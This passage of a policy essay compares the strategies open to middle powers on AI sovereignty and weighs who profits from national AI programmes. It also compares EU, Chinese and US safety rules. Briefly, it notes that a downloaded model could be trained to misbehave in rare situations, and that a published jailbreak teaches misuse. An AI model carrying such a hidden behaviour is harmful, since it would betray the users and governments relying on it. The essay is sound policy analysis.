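His other conditions are harder to meet. Members would have to commit most of their money and facilities irreversibly, because the United States would try to buy them off one at a time. A small group of exceptional researchers would have to run the project like a private company, and each government's senior representative would have no say in technical decisions. Most of the staff would have to come from the leading American laboratories and bring knowledge of those laboratories' unpublished methods.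 He thinks hiring may soon stop yielding such secrets, as the laboratories restrict what each employee knows.

The project would also need the United States to keep selling it chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield," in which the members would withhold ASML's machines and other supplies that the American industry needs if Washington blocked the chips. He hopes this threat would lead Nvidia to lobby for the project. The threat might work, but the coalition would use up its main bargaining tool just to get started. A country that trusted the United States to respond rationally to such pressure would also have less reason to want the project.

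Leicht expects a first model within months of the data centres opening and a frontier model about two years after launch, if things go well. Keeping up after that would require revenue, so members might have to push their companies to buy from the project. He warned against this kind of protection in *Import Imperatives*, but he thinks it is justified if the product is as good as its rivals.

He rejects any cheaper version. He argues that if the United States keeps decisive models to itself, a fast-follower will be too far behind to help, and if it doesn't, importing is better. This leaves out cases in which a country loses access for a few weeks, or loses only the newest models. A second-rate model would be useful then, and his earlier essay recommended keeping one for emergencies. His argument is a sound objection to spending $50 billion on a project that is supposed to reach the frontier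 and can't, but not to spending a few hundred million on a backup.

Leicht doesn't expect governments to attempt the project. He invites sceptical readers to read the essay as an explanation of why the project would never work.

### Specialise, align, share or hedge

Chatham House describes four strategies for countries that neither expect to lead in AI nor want to give up their influence over it.

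A country can *specialise* in something that others need, as the Netherlands does with ASML and Taiwan with TSMC. Chatham House recommends choosing one or two areas, blocking foreign takeovers of the important companies and trading their products for guaranteed access to AI. But ASML and TSMC took decades to reach their positions, so a government investing in 2026 has to guess which part of the supply chain will be scarce in the 2030s. If the technology changes, the government may have an excellent company that other countries don't depend on.

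A country can align with the United States or China and accept dependence in exchange for better terms. The United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to become the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data-centre programme. Alignment is the quickest way to get advanced AI, and it may suit a country that already relies on the same superpower for defence. It fails if the superpower's priorities change. Chatham House suggests written guarantees and enough local expertise to leave the arrangement, but few poorer countries have the Emirates' power to bargain for such terms.

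Countries can share the cost of computers and models and negotiate together, which makes it harder for a superpower to isolate one of them. The usual precedent is Airbus, the aircraft maker that European countries created to compete with larger American companies. A larger group has more money but also more disagreements. The EU has already had trouble getting its members to fund AI gigafactories, so a smaller group with similar needs, such as a few Nordic or Gulf states, might act faster.

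Finally, a country can *hedge* by combining foreign and domestic suppliers so that it can replace any one of them. Japan uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services, but invests in Japanese-language models for government work. Hedging takes skilled staff and strict purchasing rules, because each supplier's data formats and tools make switching a little harder. It also gives little protection against an export order if all the suppliers are American.

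Most governments combine these strategies. The Netherlands specialises through ASML and shares through the EU, while the Emirates align with the United States and still train their own models. But the strategies can conflict. A country that promises exclusive loyalty to the United States can't easily keep a Chinese supplier in reserve, and one that has used its leverage to secure an alliance has less to offer its neighbours.

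### Keeping the ability to build quickly

A country could also prepare to build its own model but wait to build it until it has to. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) call this "AI latency" in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*. They base the idea on countries such as Japan, which has the nuclear industry, skilled workforce and plutonium to make atomic bombs fairly quickly but hasn't made any.

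They recommend that a group of willing European countries start with a permanent programme to adapt open-weight models. Singapore does this with SEA-LION, a state-backed family of models that builds on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The group would also share data and computers, train specialists and get government departments used to switching between models. It would agree in advance what kind of disruption would lead it to build a full general-purpose model. All this would be useful in normal times, so it is easier to justify than an idle reserve.

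The nuclear comparison is weaker on speed. Plutonium keeps for decades, but AI chips and skills go out of date in a few years, so AI latency needs constant spending. Building a model also takes too long to help in the first weeks of a cut-off. Consider one that needs 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times as many as Apertus. With 40,000 H100s, the first phase of a large European gigafactory:

40,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

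10²⁶ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁹) = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days

Preparing the data beforehand and refining the model afterwards would add more time. The country would also need to have the chips before the crisis, since the supplier of the models could stop selling chips too. Until the new model was ready, public services would have to use one that somebody else had already trained.

Agreeing on when to start would also be difficult. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The June order covered two models, left others available and lasted 18 days. Governments would have disagreed about whether that was an emergency or an inconvenience, and the order might have ended before they settled the question.

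### A "CERN for AI"

Some researchers would prefer to pool resources in a permanent institution, often called a "CERN for AI". The original CERN lets 25 member countries share equipment that none of them would buy alone. In November 2025, France, Germany and the European Commission announced a similar effort, the European Frontier AI Initiative, and described it as the world's best-funded non-profit AI project. CFG supported it because a non-profit organisation could spend years on reliability and new methods, while commercial laboratories are under pressure to release products.

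CFG, which has also researched how to design such a laboratory, said the founders would need a specific mission, good security against spies, a leader who understood both politics and research, and a way to move money to the best projects without giving every government a veto. The comparison with CERN is least helpful on the last point. Physicists can wait several years for a machine and then publish what they find, but an AI laboratory has to buy chips before they become obsolete, and its members may not want to share results with military or commercial value.

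The initiative was supposed to start by the end of March 2026. In *Europe 2031*, Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues describe that deadline passing with no organisation in place, while advisers disagreed about whether the initiative should improve language models, look for an alternative to them, or specialise in science or industry. Their account has fictional characters, but this part covers the period before they published it.

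A project like this could produce valuable research without building a frontier model, but it would fail if governments funded it as a research institute and then expected it to replace OpenAI.

### Downloading models instead

The cheapest substitute for a national model is a free open-weight model from another country. In Global Times' *Europe’s AI ‘awakening moment’* (2026), two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that open-weight models give Europe more sovereignty than American services do, because nobody abroad can revoke a model that runs on European machines. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it was the largest open-weight model available, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

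These models are much closer to the frontier than most national ones. Epoch AI puts the gap between leading models and those just behind them at three to four months on average, down from as much as two years in 2023–24. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gets a similar result by matching each record-setting open model with the first closed model to reach the same score. The gap fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to 3.4 months for the best open model in mid-2026. Both estimates are far below the 15-month average that Tanner and colleagues cite, probably because they use newer data.

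The gap between open-weight models and the leading model changes with every release. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the best open-weight models scored 44 on the common index in June 2026, compared with 60 for the leader, and a month later Kimi K3 scored 57 while the leader was still at 60. American laboratories have released stronger models since. An average lag of a few months also hides larger gaps in some kinds of work, and in cyber defence a few months can matter a great deal.

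No one can cut off a model that a country runs on its own computers, but the developer can stop releasing new ones. Leicht asks whether Chinese companies would keep giving models away once other countries depended on them. They might stop because they needed revenue or because Beijing told them to. The loss would be gradual, since the existing models would keep working, and a country that had learned to adapt them would have time to look for alternatives. Relying on free models is therefore a much milder form of dependence than renting access.

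The Fudan researchers also say that European engineers can inspect a downloaded model, which is only partly true. Engineers can test it and record everything it sends over a network, which they can't do with a rented one. But they can't find out from its trillions of numbers whether the developer trained it to behave badly in some rare situation. Because the *Global Times* is state-owned, its writers have a motive to play down such risks. A sensible government might use Chinese models to summarise planning applications but not to control a power grid.

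Mistral Large 4 is weaker than the best Chinese open-weight models, but it is valuable partly because a European army or bank may be able to use it where it couldn't use those models. Neither Mistral nor the French government can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### *Europe 2031* and its critics

*Europe 2031*, a work of fiction by Juijn and colleagues, is the best-known argument that Europe should secure access to American AI instead of competing with it. It follows a French official at the European Commission and a German who runs an AI company in San Francisco. The early chapters retell real events from January 2025 onwards. In the later chapters, Europe fails to build enough data centres, requires its public bodies to use inferior European models and loses much of its tax revenue to American AI companies. In 2029 the United States rations Europe's access to computing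 power.

In the story, Europe's last source of leverage by March 2031 is ASML. The United States demands control of the company and threatens to cut Europe off from all American AI, while China threatens to restrict rare-earth exports if Europe agrees. The story ends before European leaders decide whether to submit to the United States, turn to China, or refuse both and lose access to essential supplies.

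In an epilogue set in 2034, Caroline explains what Europe should have done. Europe had 5% of the world's AI compute in 2026 and could have reached 15–20% in five years by inviting American cloud companies to build there. Special zones would have cut permit times from two years to three months. Washington would then have hesitated to cut Europe off, for fear of losing access to those data centres. She also wanted a small coalition of middle powers, investment in industrial robots, and labour laws like Denmark's, which make it easier to dismiss workers but give them generous support and retraining.

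Max von Thun replied with a short story of his own, in which Europe subsidises American data centres, the AI boom collapses and a US president switches off the region's cloud services during a war over Greenland. He argues that fiction can make almost any policy look wise. He agrees that dependence is dangerous and that a coalition is needed, but thinks the proposed remedy would increase the danger. American companies already dominate Europe's cloud computing, and no European law could stop them from obeying an order from Washington.

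Von Thun would rather Europe use its market as leverage while it develops its own technology. He cites a calculation that, if American AI companies could sell only at home, they would have to earn $2,400 a month from each of 70 million office workers. That comes to about $2 trillion a year, so he thinks they can't afford to lose European customers. A reader commented on the article that this leverage works only if the companies depend on selling subscriptions, and that losing Europe would matter much less if computing power is scarce and American businesses will pay more for it.

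The most detailed reply is by Frederike Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*. She points out that 15% sounds modest only because it hides how fast the world total is supposed to grow. On the scenario's assumptions, Europe would need 55 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2031, up from about 2. Running all year, they would use:

55 GW × 8,760 hours = about 480 terawatt-hours

That is more electricity than Germany consumed in 2024. The *Moonshot* estimate of $275–300 billion for 5–6 gigawatts is about $50 billion per gigawatt, so the extra 53 gigawatts would cost roughly $2.7 trillion. American companies would pay much of that, but they would want cheap power, tax breaks and weaker environmental rules in return.

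Kaltheuner also identifies five premises that the plan needs:

1. AI spreads through the economy in years instead of decades.
2. The best models keep a real and lasting lead.
3. The companies that own them make large profits.
4. The countries that use them gain more than they pay.
5. Europe can become a leader in industrial AI and robotics.

If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three. But the premises aren't independent. Rapid self-improvement by AI would make the first four more likely, so the joint probability is probably higher. Even a one-in-three chance of economic ruin would justify spending a lot to guard against it. Kaltheuner's better argument is that the scenario describes the harm from doing too little in vivid detail but ignores the risk of spending trillions on a mistake. If models become cheap and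 interchangeable, Europe will have paid heavily for access that anyone can buy at a low price.

She finds the promised security guarantees unconvincing. In the story itself, the United States rations computing power in 2029 because power is scarce, not to punish Europe, and a treaty is unlikely to hold if keeping it means turning away American customers. The members of the proposed coalition would also be competing with one another for the same chips.

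Kaltheuner proposes a partial alternative, in which governments buy open-weight and European services, insist on being able to change suppliers, and fund research into other kinds of AI. These measures would cost far less than building 55 gigawatts of capacity and would be useful in most scenarios. They would help Europe least in the scenario that *Europe 2031* describes, where only the newest models are good enough and nobody shares them.

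Data centres in Europe might still help if the machines could run non-American models. The US government can order a company to withdraw its model from a site near Frankfurt, but it can't quickly remove the chips. As with the gigafactories, European governments would need a firm right to take over some of the machines in an emergency. They could then load Mistral Large 4 or a Chinese model and keep essential services running. American owners would resist granting this right or charge a great deal for it, and Europe would have to negotiate it before the owners built the sites.

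## Who gains from national AI policy

Nvidia is the clearest winner so far. It supplies many of the chips for national computing programmes, a business it calls "sovereign AI". In Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said this business brought in more than $30 billion in the year to January 2026, over three times the previous year's figure. That was about 14% of Nvidia's total revenue of $215.9 billion (Nvidia, 2026).

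### What the chip makers earn

Private companies probably paid most of the $30 billion, since the public programmes in Canada, Britain and the EU commit only a few billion dollars between them over several years. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Kress said the sovereign business ran mainly through regional "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips. She pointed out that a country can give such a company land and power that it would never give a foreign cloud giant. A neocloud's customers may also be foreign, because the cloud giants rent capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own.

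Kress said the customers behind the $30 billion were mostly based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. But the chips may be in other countries. Nvidia's annual accounts assign revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters, and *Segment Information*, a note in those accounts, states that the end customer and shipping location may be different. Nebius, a neocloud that Nvidia has helped to grow, has its headquarters in Amsterdam but also runs data centres in the United States.

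Nvidia's sovereign AI revenue more than tripled again in the quarter to October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*. If the same quarter of 2025 was about average for its year, the new figure would be above $22 billion, nearly a fifth of the $115.8 billion total in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. This estimate is rough because Nvidia doesn't report sales to sovereign customers separately. It divides its data-centre sales only into the largest cloud and internet companies and everyone else.

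Nvidia keeps a large part of what these customers pay. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of producing the goods, was 74.8% in that quarter. The large EU gigafactory in the earlier example had €2.5 billion of chips and at most €1.19 billion of public money. If Nvidia supplied all the chips at that margin, its gross profit would be about €1.9 billion, well above the whole subsidy.

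Without the gigafactory, Nvidia could still earn the €1.9 billion by selling the same chips to someone else, since it expects demand to exceed supply until at least January 2028. National programmes give it a wider choice of customers. Five big cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and some of them design their own chips. A ministry or a regional cloud company is much less likely to become a competitor.

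Some national cloud companies will also owe Nvidia part of their income. Lenders usually want a data centre to have a long-term customer before they finance it. Under a scheme that Kress described in August, Nvidia promises to pay for part of a neocloud's capacity whether or not anyone uses it. In return, it takes a share of the rental revenue above that guaranteed minimum. Suppose the minimum is $100 million a year, the neocloud earns $300 million and Nvidia's share is 10% (invented figures). Nvidia would collect $20 million a year on top of what it earned from selling the chips. This is why Kress said it gets "paid twice". Nvidia also takes a risk, since it would have to pay if customers didn't come. But a company that a government presents as its independent national cloud could rely on Nvidia for its ability to borrow as well as for its chips.

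### What a sovereign cloud gives the buyer

The large American cloud companies earn money from the same anxieties by selling "sovereign clouds", which keep data, and usually staff, within the customer's country or region. Amazon, Google and Microsoft don't report this revenue separately, so outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from governments.

In one common arrangement, the American company runs the service through a local subsidiary, as Amazon does in Germany. In the other, a local company runs it with American technology, as Orange and Capgemini do in France through Bleu, which is based on Microsoft's cloud. A state gets more control by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but it has to do more of the work itself.

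| | American company's local subsidiary | Local company with American technology | State's own machines and open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of data | Local | Local | Local |
| Operating staff | Local employees of an American group | Local company | State or its contractor |
| Exposure to American demands for data | Remains | Much lower | Very low |
| Source of software updates | American company | American company | State, or outside developers it chooses |
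| Source of chips | Mostly American designs | Mostly American designs | Mostly American designs |
| Where the profit goes | Mostly to the American parent | Split between the partners | No cloud profit |

Storing data locally protects it from foreign governments less than buyers may assume. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without French approval. He said under oath that he couldn't, but added that such a transfer had never happened.

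Encryption helps if the customer holds the keys, because the provider can then hand over only unreadable files. It helps less with AI, because a model answering a question about a patient's record has to work on the readable text, at least inside the chip. Special hardware can shield that text from the data centre's staff, but the customer then has to trust the company that designed the hardware.

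A sovereign cloud therefore gives its buyer useful protection against careless handling of data and some protection against foreign courts. It protects much less against a cut-off of American support. If the American partner withdrew, a local operator could keep the machines running, but without security updates the service would become unsafe within months, and any American model that the partner hosted elsewhere would become unavailable at once.

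### The AI Now Institute's criticism

The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays on five countries and the EU, argues that governments use the national interest to justify spending public money on AI without showing what the public gets. Amba Kak, who wrote the summary, thinks the benefits go mainly to a few large companies, most of them American.

The argument is that a few companies control the chips, cloud services and expertise that AI needs, so a government that wants to promote AI ends up as their partner or customer. It may also become what Kak calls a "de-risking state", which creates a profitable new market for private companies while bearing most of the risk itself. Once officials regard big technology companies as security assets, they have a reason to protect those companies from regulators.

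Kak's best European example is the EU's AI Act. France, Germany and Italy argued in 2023 that strict rules for general-purpose models would make Europe less competitive, reportedly after lobbying by Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. In February 2024 Microsoft took a minority stake in Mistral. Kak thinks the deal undermined the claim that light rules would produce independent European companies.

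Later events support much of the criticism about who benefits, but the evidence that national policies caused those benefits is weaker. The five largest American owners of AI compute have increased their share of the world's total since early 2024, while national programmes have multiplied. Most of that increase came from the companies' own spending, which would have happened without the programmes. Nvidia's revenue from sovereign customers is better evidence, because those customers bought chips at least partly in the name of independence.

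Aleph Alpha's history also supports the criticism. Governments had argued for weaker rules partly for the company's sake, but within a year of the dispute over the AI Act it had turned away from training its own models, as the AI Now Institute describes in later work on Europe. Mistral is a counterexample, because it still trains its own models and Microsoft doesn't control it. The Dutch company ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025.

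The record on scrutiny is mixed. American courts found that Google had an illegal monopoly despite its importance in the competition with China, and the EU's AI Act includes obligations for general-purpose models. But the European Commission has since proposed loosening the Act. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, suggested in his 2024 report on EU competitiveness that leading European companies should be protected from antitrust enforcement when they cooperate on AI. That would weaken scrutiny to benefit European firms rather than American ones, and smaller customers could suffer in either case.

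The idea of the de-risking state fits some programmes better than others. The EU's gigafactory contracts leave the risk of building a site with the private consortium, and the public gets computing time for its money. Taxpayers bear more risk when the state pays for a machine in advance, but the public then owns it.

Kak's most useful demand is that governments compare AI spending with other uses of the money, such as school lunches or home healthcare. The collection's chapter on South Africa describes a government convinced that AI is crucial to development but unable to explain how it will help with unemployment or unreliable electricity. Officials who can't explain how AI will help with such problems haven't justified the spending, even if little of the money goes to Nvidia.

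### "For whom, to what end, and to whose benefit"

In a 2024 article in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, Daniel Mügge, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, asked "to what end, and to whose benefit" the EU pursues AI sovereignty. The word "sovereignty" tends to merge two aims. The first is to gain power relative to the United States and China, mainly by strengthening Europe's own AI industry. The second is to give Europeans more power over AI itself, including the power to reject uses they don't think are worth having. Mügge found that EU policy had favoured the first aim.

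The difference matters to a warehouse worker in Antwerp whose employer tracks her every movement with AI. Replacing an American tracking system with a Belgian one would count as progress towards sovereignty in the competitive sense, but it would not change her working day. A rule limiting the tracking would help her regardless of who made the system.

European companies have an interest in blurring this distinction. The AI Now Institute found that they cite trust, control and "Europeanness" as reasons to choose their products over more capable American ones. These companies also rely partly on American venture capital, so some of the profit from a European champion would leave Europe.

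One can defend the competitive version as a means to the other, because a regulator has less to fear from a foreign company's threat to withdraw if a domestic product is available. That defence works only if the government then regulates. If it weakens its rules to help the domestic industry grow, it gives up the protection the industry was supposed to make possible.

### Trade and poorer countries

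In *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024), Susan Aaronson, who studies digital trade at George Washington University, examines how national AI policies can harm other countries. She accepts that governments can support AI without discriminating against foreigners. But local companies press officials to limit foreign competition, and officials are tempted to use trade restrictions to change other governments' behaviour. She warns that such policies could alienate allies and lead other countries to respond in kind. They could also, even unintentionally, make it harder for countries with less money, expertise and data to build AI for their own needs.

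The chip shortage shows how this can happen without trade restrictions. When Nvidia can't fill all its orders, a rich government's order may delay a poorer customer's. Kress told investors in August that memory chip prices were rising sharply, in large part because of AI data centres. The companies that make this memory also supply phones and laptops, so people who will never use a national supercomputer may pay more for a cheap phone. American companies cause much more of the shortage than national programmes do, but the programmes add to it.

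Aaronson's argument applies less well to policies that release technology instead of withholding it. China wants to lead the world in AI for its own ends, yet its companies' open-weight models are among the most capable systems that a university in Nairobi can download for free. Switzerland published its Apertus model along with the training data and methods. By contrast, the American AI Diffusion Rule would have limited the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy, whether or not those countries posed any danger. A country that builds its own AI can choose to publish it, at some cost to its companies.

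### Power over a country's own citizens

A state that controls AI can use it to monitor its own people. Surveillance used to require many officials to listen to calls and read files, which limited how many people a government could watch. AI can do much of that work cheaply.

Democracies run this risk too. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm that counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. Many of the families fell into debt. A Dutch authority ran the system under Dutch law, and that national control did not prevent the harm.

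In India, the government's digital platforms for identity, payments and data sharing have helped create a profitable domestic market. Jyoti Panday and Mila Samdub, who wrote the India chapter of the AI Now collection, warn of "significant costs when it comes to citizens' rights and state power". They expect public uses of AI to be built on these platforms.

Foreign or private ownership of AI sometimes acts as a check on governments. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Governments rightly fear a supplier's power to switch off a service, but in that case the power restrained a government. A state that owns its model and machines doesn't have to worry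 about such a refusal. Companies are an unreliable check, though, because they can also sell surveillance to anyone who pays.

### The defenders' replies

Supporters of national AI point to tax revenue. ASML, which does much of its work in the Netherlands, is a good example, with income taxes of about €1.7 billion for 2024. A national cloud company is a much less promising source of tax. If it buys €2.5 billion of chips and writes them off over five years, it can deduct €500 million a year from its taxable profits. Most of the valuable work happened at Nvidia, which pays most of its tax in other countries.

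The case for **local languages** is stronger. Islam Al Khatib, who criticizes the Emirati government elsewhere in the AI Now collection, accepts that the Jais model offers generative AI to 400 million Arabic speakers. Commercial developers might have supported Arabic anyway because the market is large, but they have less reason to support a language with few speakers. A country with such a language can still improve an existing model instead of building its own. Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. This was cheap and quick, but Iceland can't keep the model if OpenAI withdraws it.

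Whether **public services** are better hosted at home or abroad depends on the threat. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, which later decided to switch to European open-source software. Ukraine's government data was safer abroad. Days before the Russian invasion in 2022, the country changed its law so that it could move the data to foreign clouds, out of reach of Russian missiles.

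**Democratic control** is the most direct reply to the risk at home. Voters can remove a government but not Nvidia's board, and a parliament has much less power over executives in California than over its own government. After the childcare benefits scandal, for example, the Dutch parliament questioned ministers and officials in public, and the government resigned in January 2021.

But the parents had waited years by then, while the authorities withheld information and courts often sided with the authorities. Domestic ownership gave the Dutch people the legal power to correct the system, but they could use that power only after journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament had found out how the system worked. A government that wants credit for democratic control would have to publish what its systems do and let the people they affect challenge the results.

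## Whether national AI programmes split safety standards

An AI model that helps someone design a virus or break into a power grid can harm people far from the country that built it. Critics of AI nationalism argue that safety therefore needs common rules and shared test results, and that national programmes undermine both. States may write incompatible rules, so that a developer can't obey one country's law without breaking another's. They may loosen their rules to help their own companies. They may also keep test results and incident reports secret, so that each country has to discover the same danger for itself.

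### What a developer must do before releasing a model

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The Swiss model Apertus falls just below that threshold. Developers of models above it must also evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks this reveals and report serious incidents. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but the EU's AI Office can demand documents and test the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

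China's system is closer to licensing. Before a company can offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. A national standard in effect since November 2025 describes the test. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it shouldn't answer. The risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy, but the list begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system.

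The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. It also makes sure that they don't break into computer systems in unintended ways.
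2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so two companies could pass audits whose results can't be compared. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". American developers do have some binding duties under state law. Since January 2026, for example, California has required the largest ones to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state.

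| | EU AI Act | Chinese rules for public services | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Voluntary |
| Approval before release | No | In effect, yes | No |
| Main concerns | Large-scale harm, copyright | Political content, discrimination, privacy | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Who checks | The developer, then the AI Office | The developer, then the regulator | The company, then an outside auditor |
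| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Fines or suspension of the service | None |

Most of these duties differ but don't conflict, because a company can do everything on all three lists. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed both the accord and the EU's 2025 code of practice, which explains how to comply with the AI Act. The code already includes outside evaluation of the riskiest models, so the accord probably adds little to their work. The three companies don't offer their models to the public in mainland China, so few frontier models have to meet all three sets of requirements.

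Chinese and American standards for AI models conflict on political content. In an evaluation published in September 2025, the American government's testing body faulted DeepSeek's models for repeating misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. A model that does well on the political part of the Chinese test is therefore likely to do badly on this part of the American one. This conflict has little to do with preventing disasters. A developer can release one version for China and another for everyone else, and test both in the same way for whether they help with weapons.

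Rules about who may inspect a model are harder to reconcile. The June 2026 order barred every foreign national from using Fable 5. If the AI Office had already held its full powers and demanded access to the model, Anthropic would have had to disobey either Washington or Brussels. A Chinese developer could face a similar choice, since China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in the country to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. That ban might cover a European request for training records. Releasing a second version of the model wouldn't help in either case.

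### Looser rules for domestic companies

The EU is the best recent example of a government loosening its rules. According to Chatham House, it weakened and delayed parts of the AI Act after member states worried about the Act's effect on would-be European AI champions. The strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. Amendments that took effect that July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

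The delay was partly due to concern for European companies, but the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow also weren't ready. That would have been a problem even if every AI company in Europe had been foreign. The amendments delayed some protections for job applicants and patients, but they kept the main duties for frontier models, which are the rules most relevant to a catastrophe.

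Chatham House expects governments to become less willing to regulate AI as they come to see falling behind as a threat to their survival. It notes that Trump revoked several of his predecessor's orders on AI and that Japan has relaxed its rules. It also worries that some countries could advertise a lack of safeguards to attract buyers, as a few already do with spyware. It considers Russia the main candidate but does not claim that Russia has done this with AI.

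Companies have an interest in encouraging this competition. The law article *AI regulation* argues that governments use AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property law to promote their national interests, and that companies exploit the rivalry and sometimes try to capture the rules. The French, German and Italian campaign against strict rules in 2023 fits this description. But Chatham House says a company may emphasise safety when that helps it keep its market position, so companies don't always lobby against strict rules.

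*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), another law article, argues that when every country drops safeguards to get ahead, all of them end up more vulnerable. A government that cuts regulation for national advantage has to assume that its lead will last, that lighter rules will speed up development and that the country will be safer. The small gap between the best American and Chinese models makes the first assumption doubtful. Whether the other two hold depends on which rule is dropped. Dropping a form that nobody reads might save time without reducing safety, but dropping tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons would save a few weeks and could be disastrous.

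### When strict rules pay

National interest can also lead a government to make its rules stricter. Papyshev and Chan (2026), in *AI regulatory strategies for digital sovereignty*, use game theory to model the dilemma of an EU regulator. Strict rules can protect local companies' market share, but they can also deprive Europeans of the best foreign AI. Papyshev and Chan find that strict rules are rational only if they burden foreign companies more than local ones and the foreign companies' technological advantage is significant but not overwhelming.

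A much simpler calculation than theirs, with invented numbers, shows why both conditions matter. Suppose following strict rules costs local companies €20 million, and they earn €5 million from each large customer that switches from a foreign supplier. Each customer that switches loses whatever extra value the foreign product provided.

| Extra value of the foreign product, per customer | Customers who switch | Gain to local companies | Loss to customers | Cost of following the rules | Net result |
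|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 2 | €10 million | €2 million | €20 million | −€12 million |
| €3 million | 20 | €100 million | €60 million | €20 million | +€20 million |
| €8 million | 20 | €100 million | €160 million | €20 million | −€80 million |

When the foreign product is only slightly better, most customers already buy locally, so the rules bring local companies few new customers. When it is far better, the customers who switch lose more than the local companies gain. If the rules burden everyone equally, nobody switches and the €20 million is only a cost.

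Europe looks closer to the bottom row, because American companies dominate its cloud market and Mistral's best model is well behind the leaders. Papyshev and Chan apply their model to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI and conclude that the EU's strategy depends on how the rules redistribute market power, how competitive American technology is, and how well Europe and the United States cooperate.

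The trade-off in the model is between market share and access to technology, but a regulator who also wants to prevent accidents has a reason to be strict even when local companies gain nothing. The model still explains why foreign governments are suspicious of strict rules. If a European rule benefits Europe mainly when it hurts foreign companies, the American government has some reason to treat it as a trade barrier, even if European officials sincerely regard it as a safety measure.

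### Test results and incident reports that stay at home

The June 2026 order is an example of secrecy about test results, because the Commerce Department didn't publish the evidence behind it. If officials had found a serious danger, testers in London and Brussels needed to know about it. Otherwise, the officials had cut off allied hospitals and banks without good reason. A company decided not to give the British institute Mythos 5.1 before its September release. It isn't publicly known whether the American government influenced that decision.

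Incident reports face similar barriers. Developers of the largest models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which generally has to keep companies' information confidential. Under the White House accord, reports from internal teams and auditors go to a committee of the company's board. An American company could therefore follow the accord while a foreign government that uses its model learns nothing about a problem.

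American policy on this may change. In October 2026 Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the force has 120 days to make recommendations and that its work includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks. Clayton runs agencies that regularly share secrets with allies, though an intelligence chief may not be the most natural person to promote openness with foreigners.

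Some secrecy is sensible, because a published description of a jailbreak also shows people how to use it. In other fields, governments share dangerous details only among officials who need them. This approach does harm when governments use nationality to decide who needs the details, since a British power company may be just as exposed as an American one.

### What the Huawei sanctions did to shared standards

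Telecoms offers better evidence than AI of what happens when national security rules interfere with international standards. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List. Huawei was a leading member of 3GPP, the partnership of standards organisations that writes the specifications for mobile networks. Companies bring proposals to its meetings and argue over them until they agree on a text. After the listing, American companies had to work out whether discussing technology with Huawei's engineers at these meetings might count as an illegal export.

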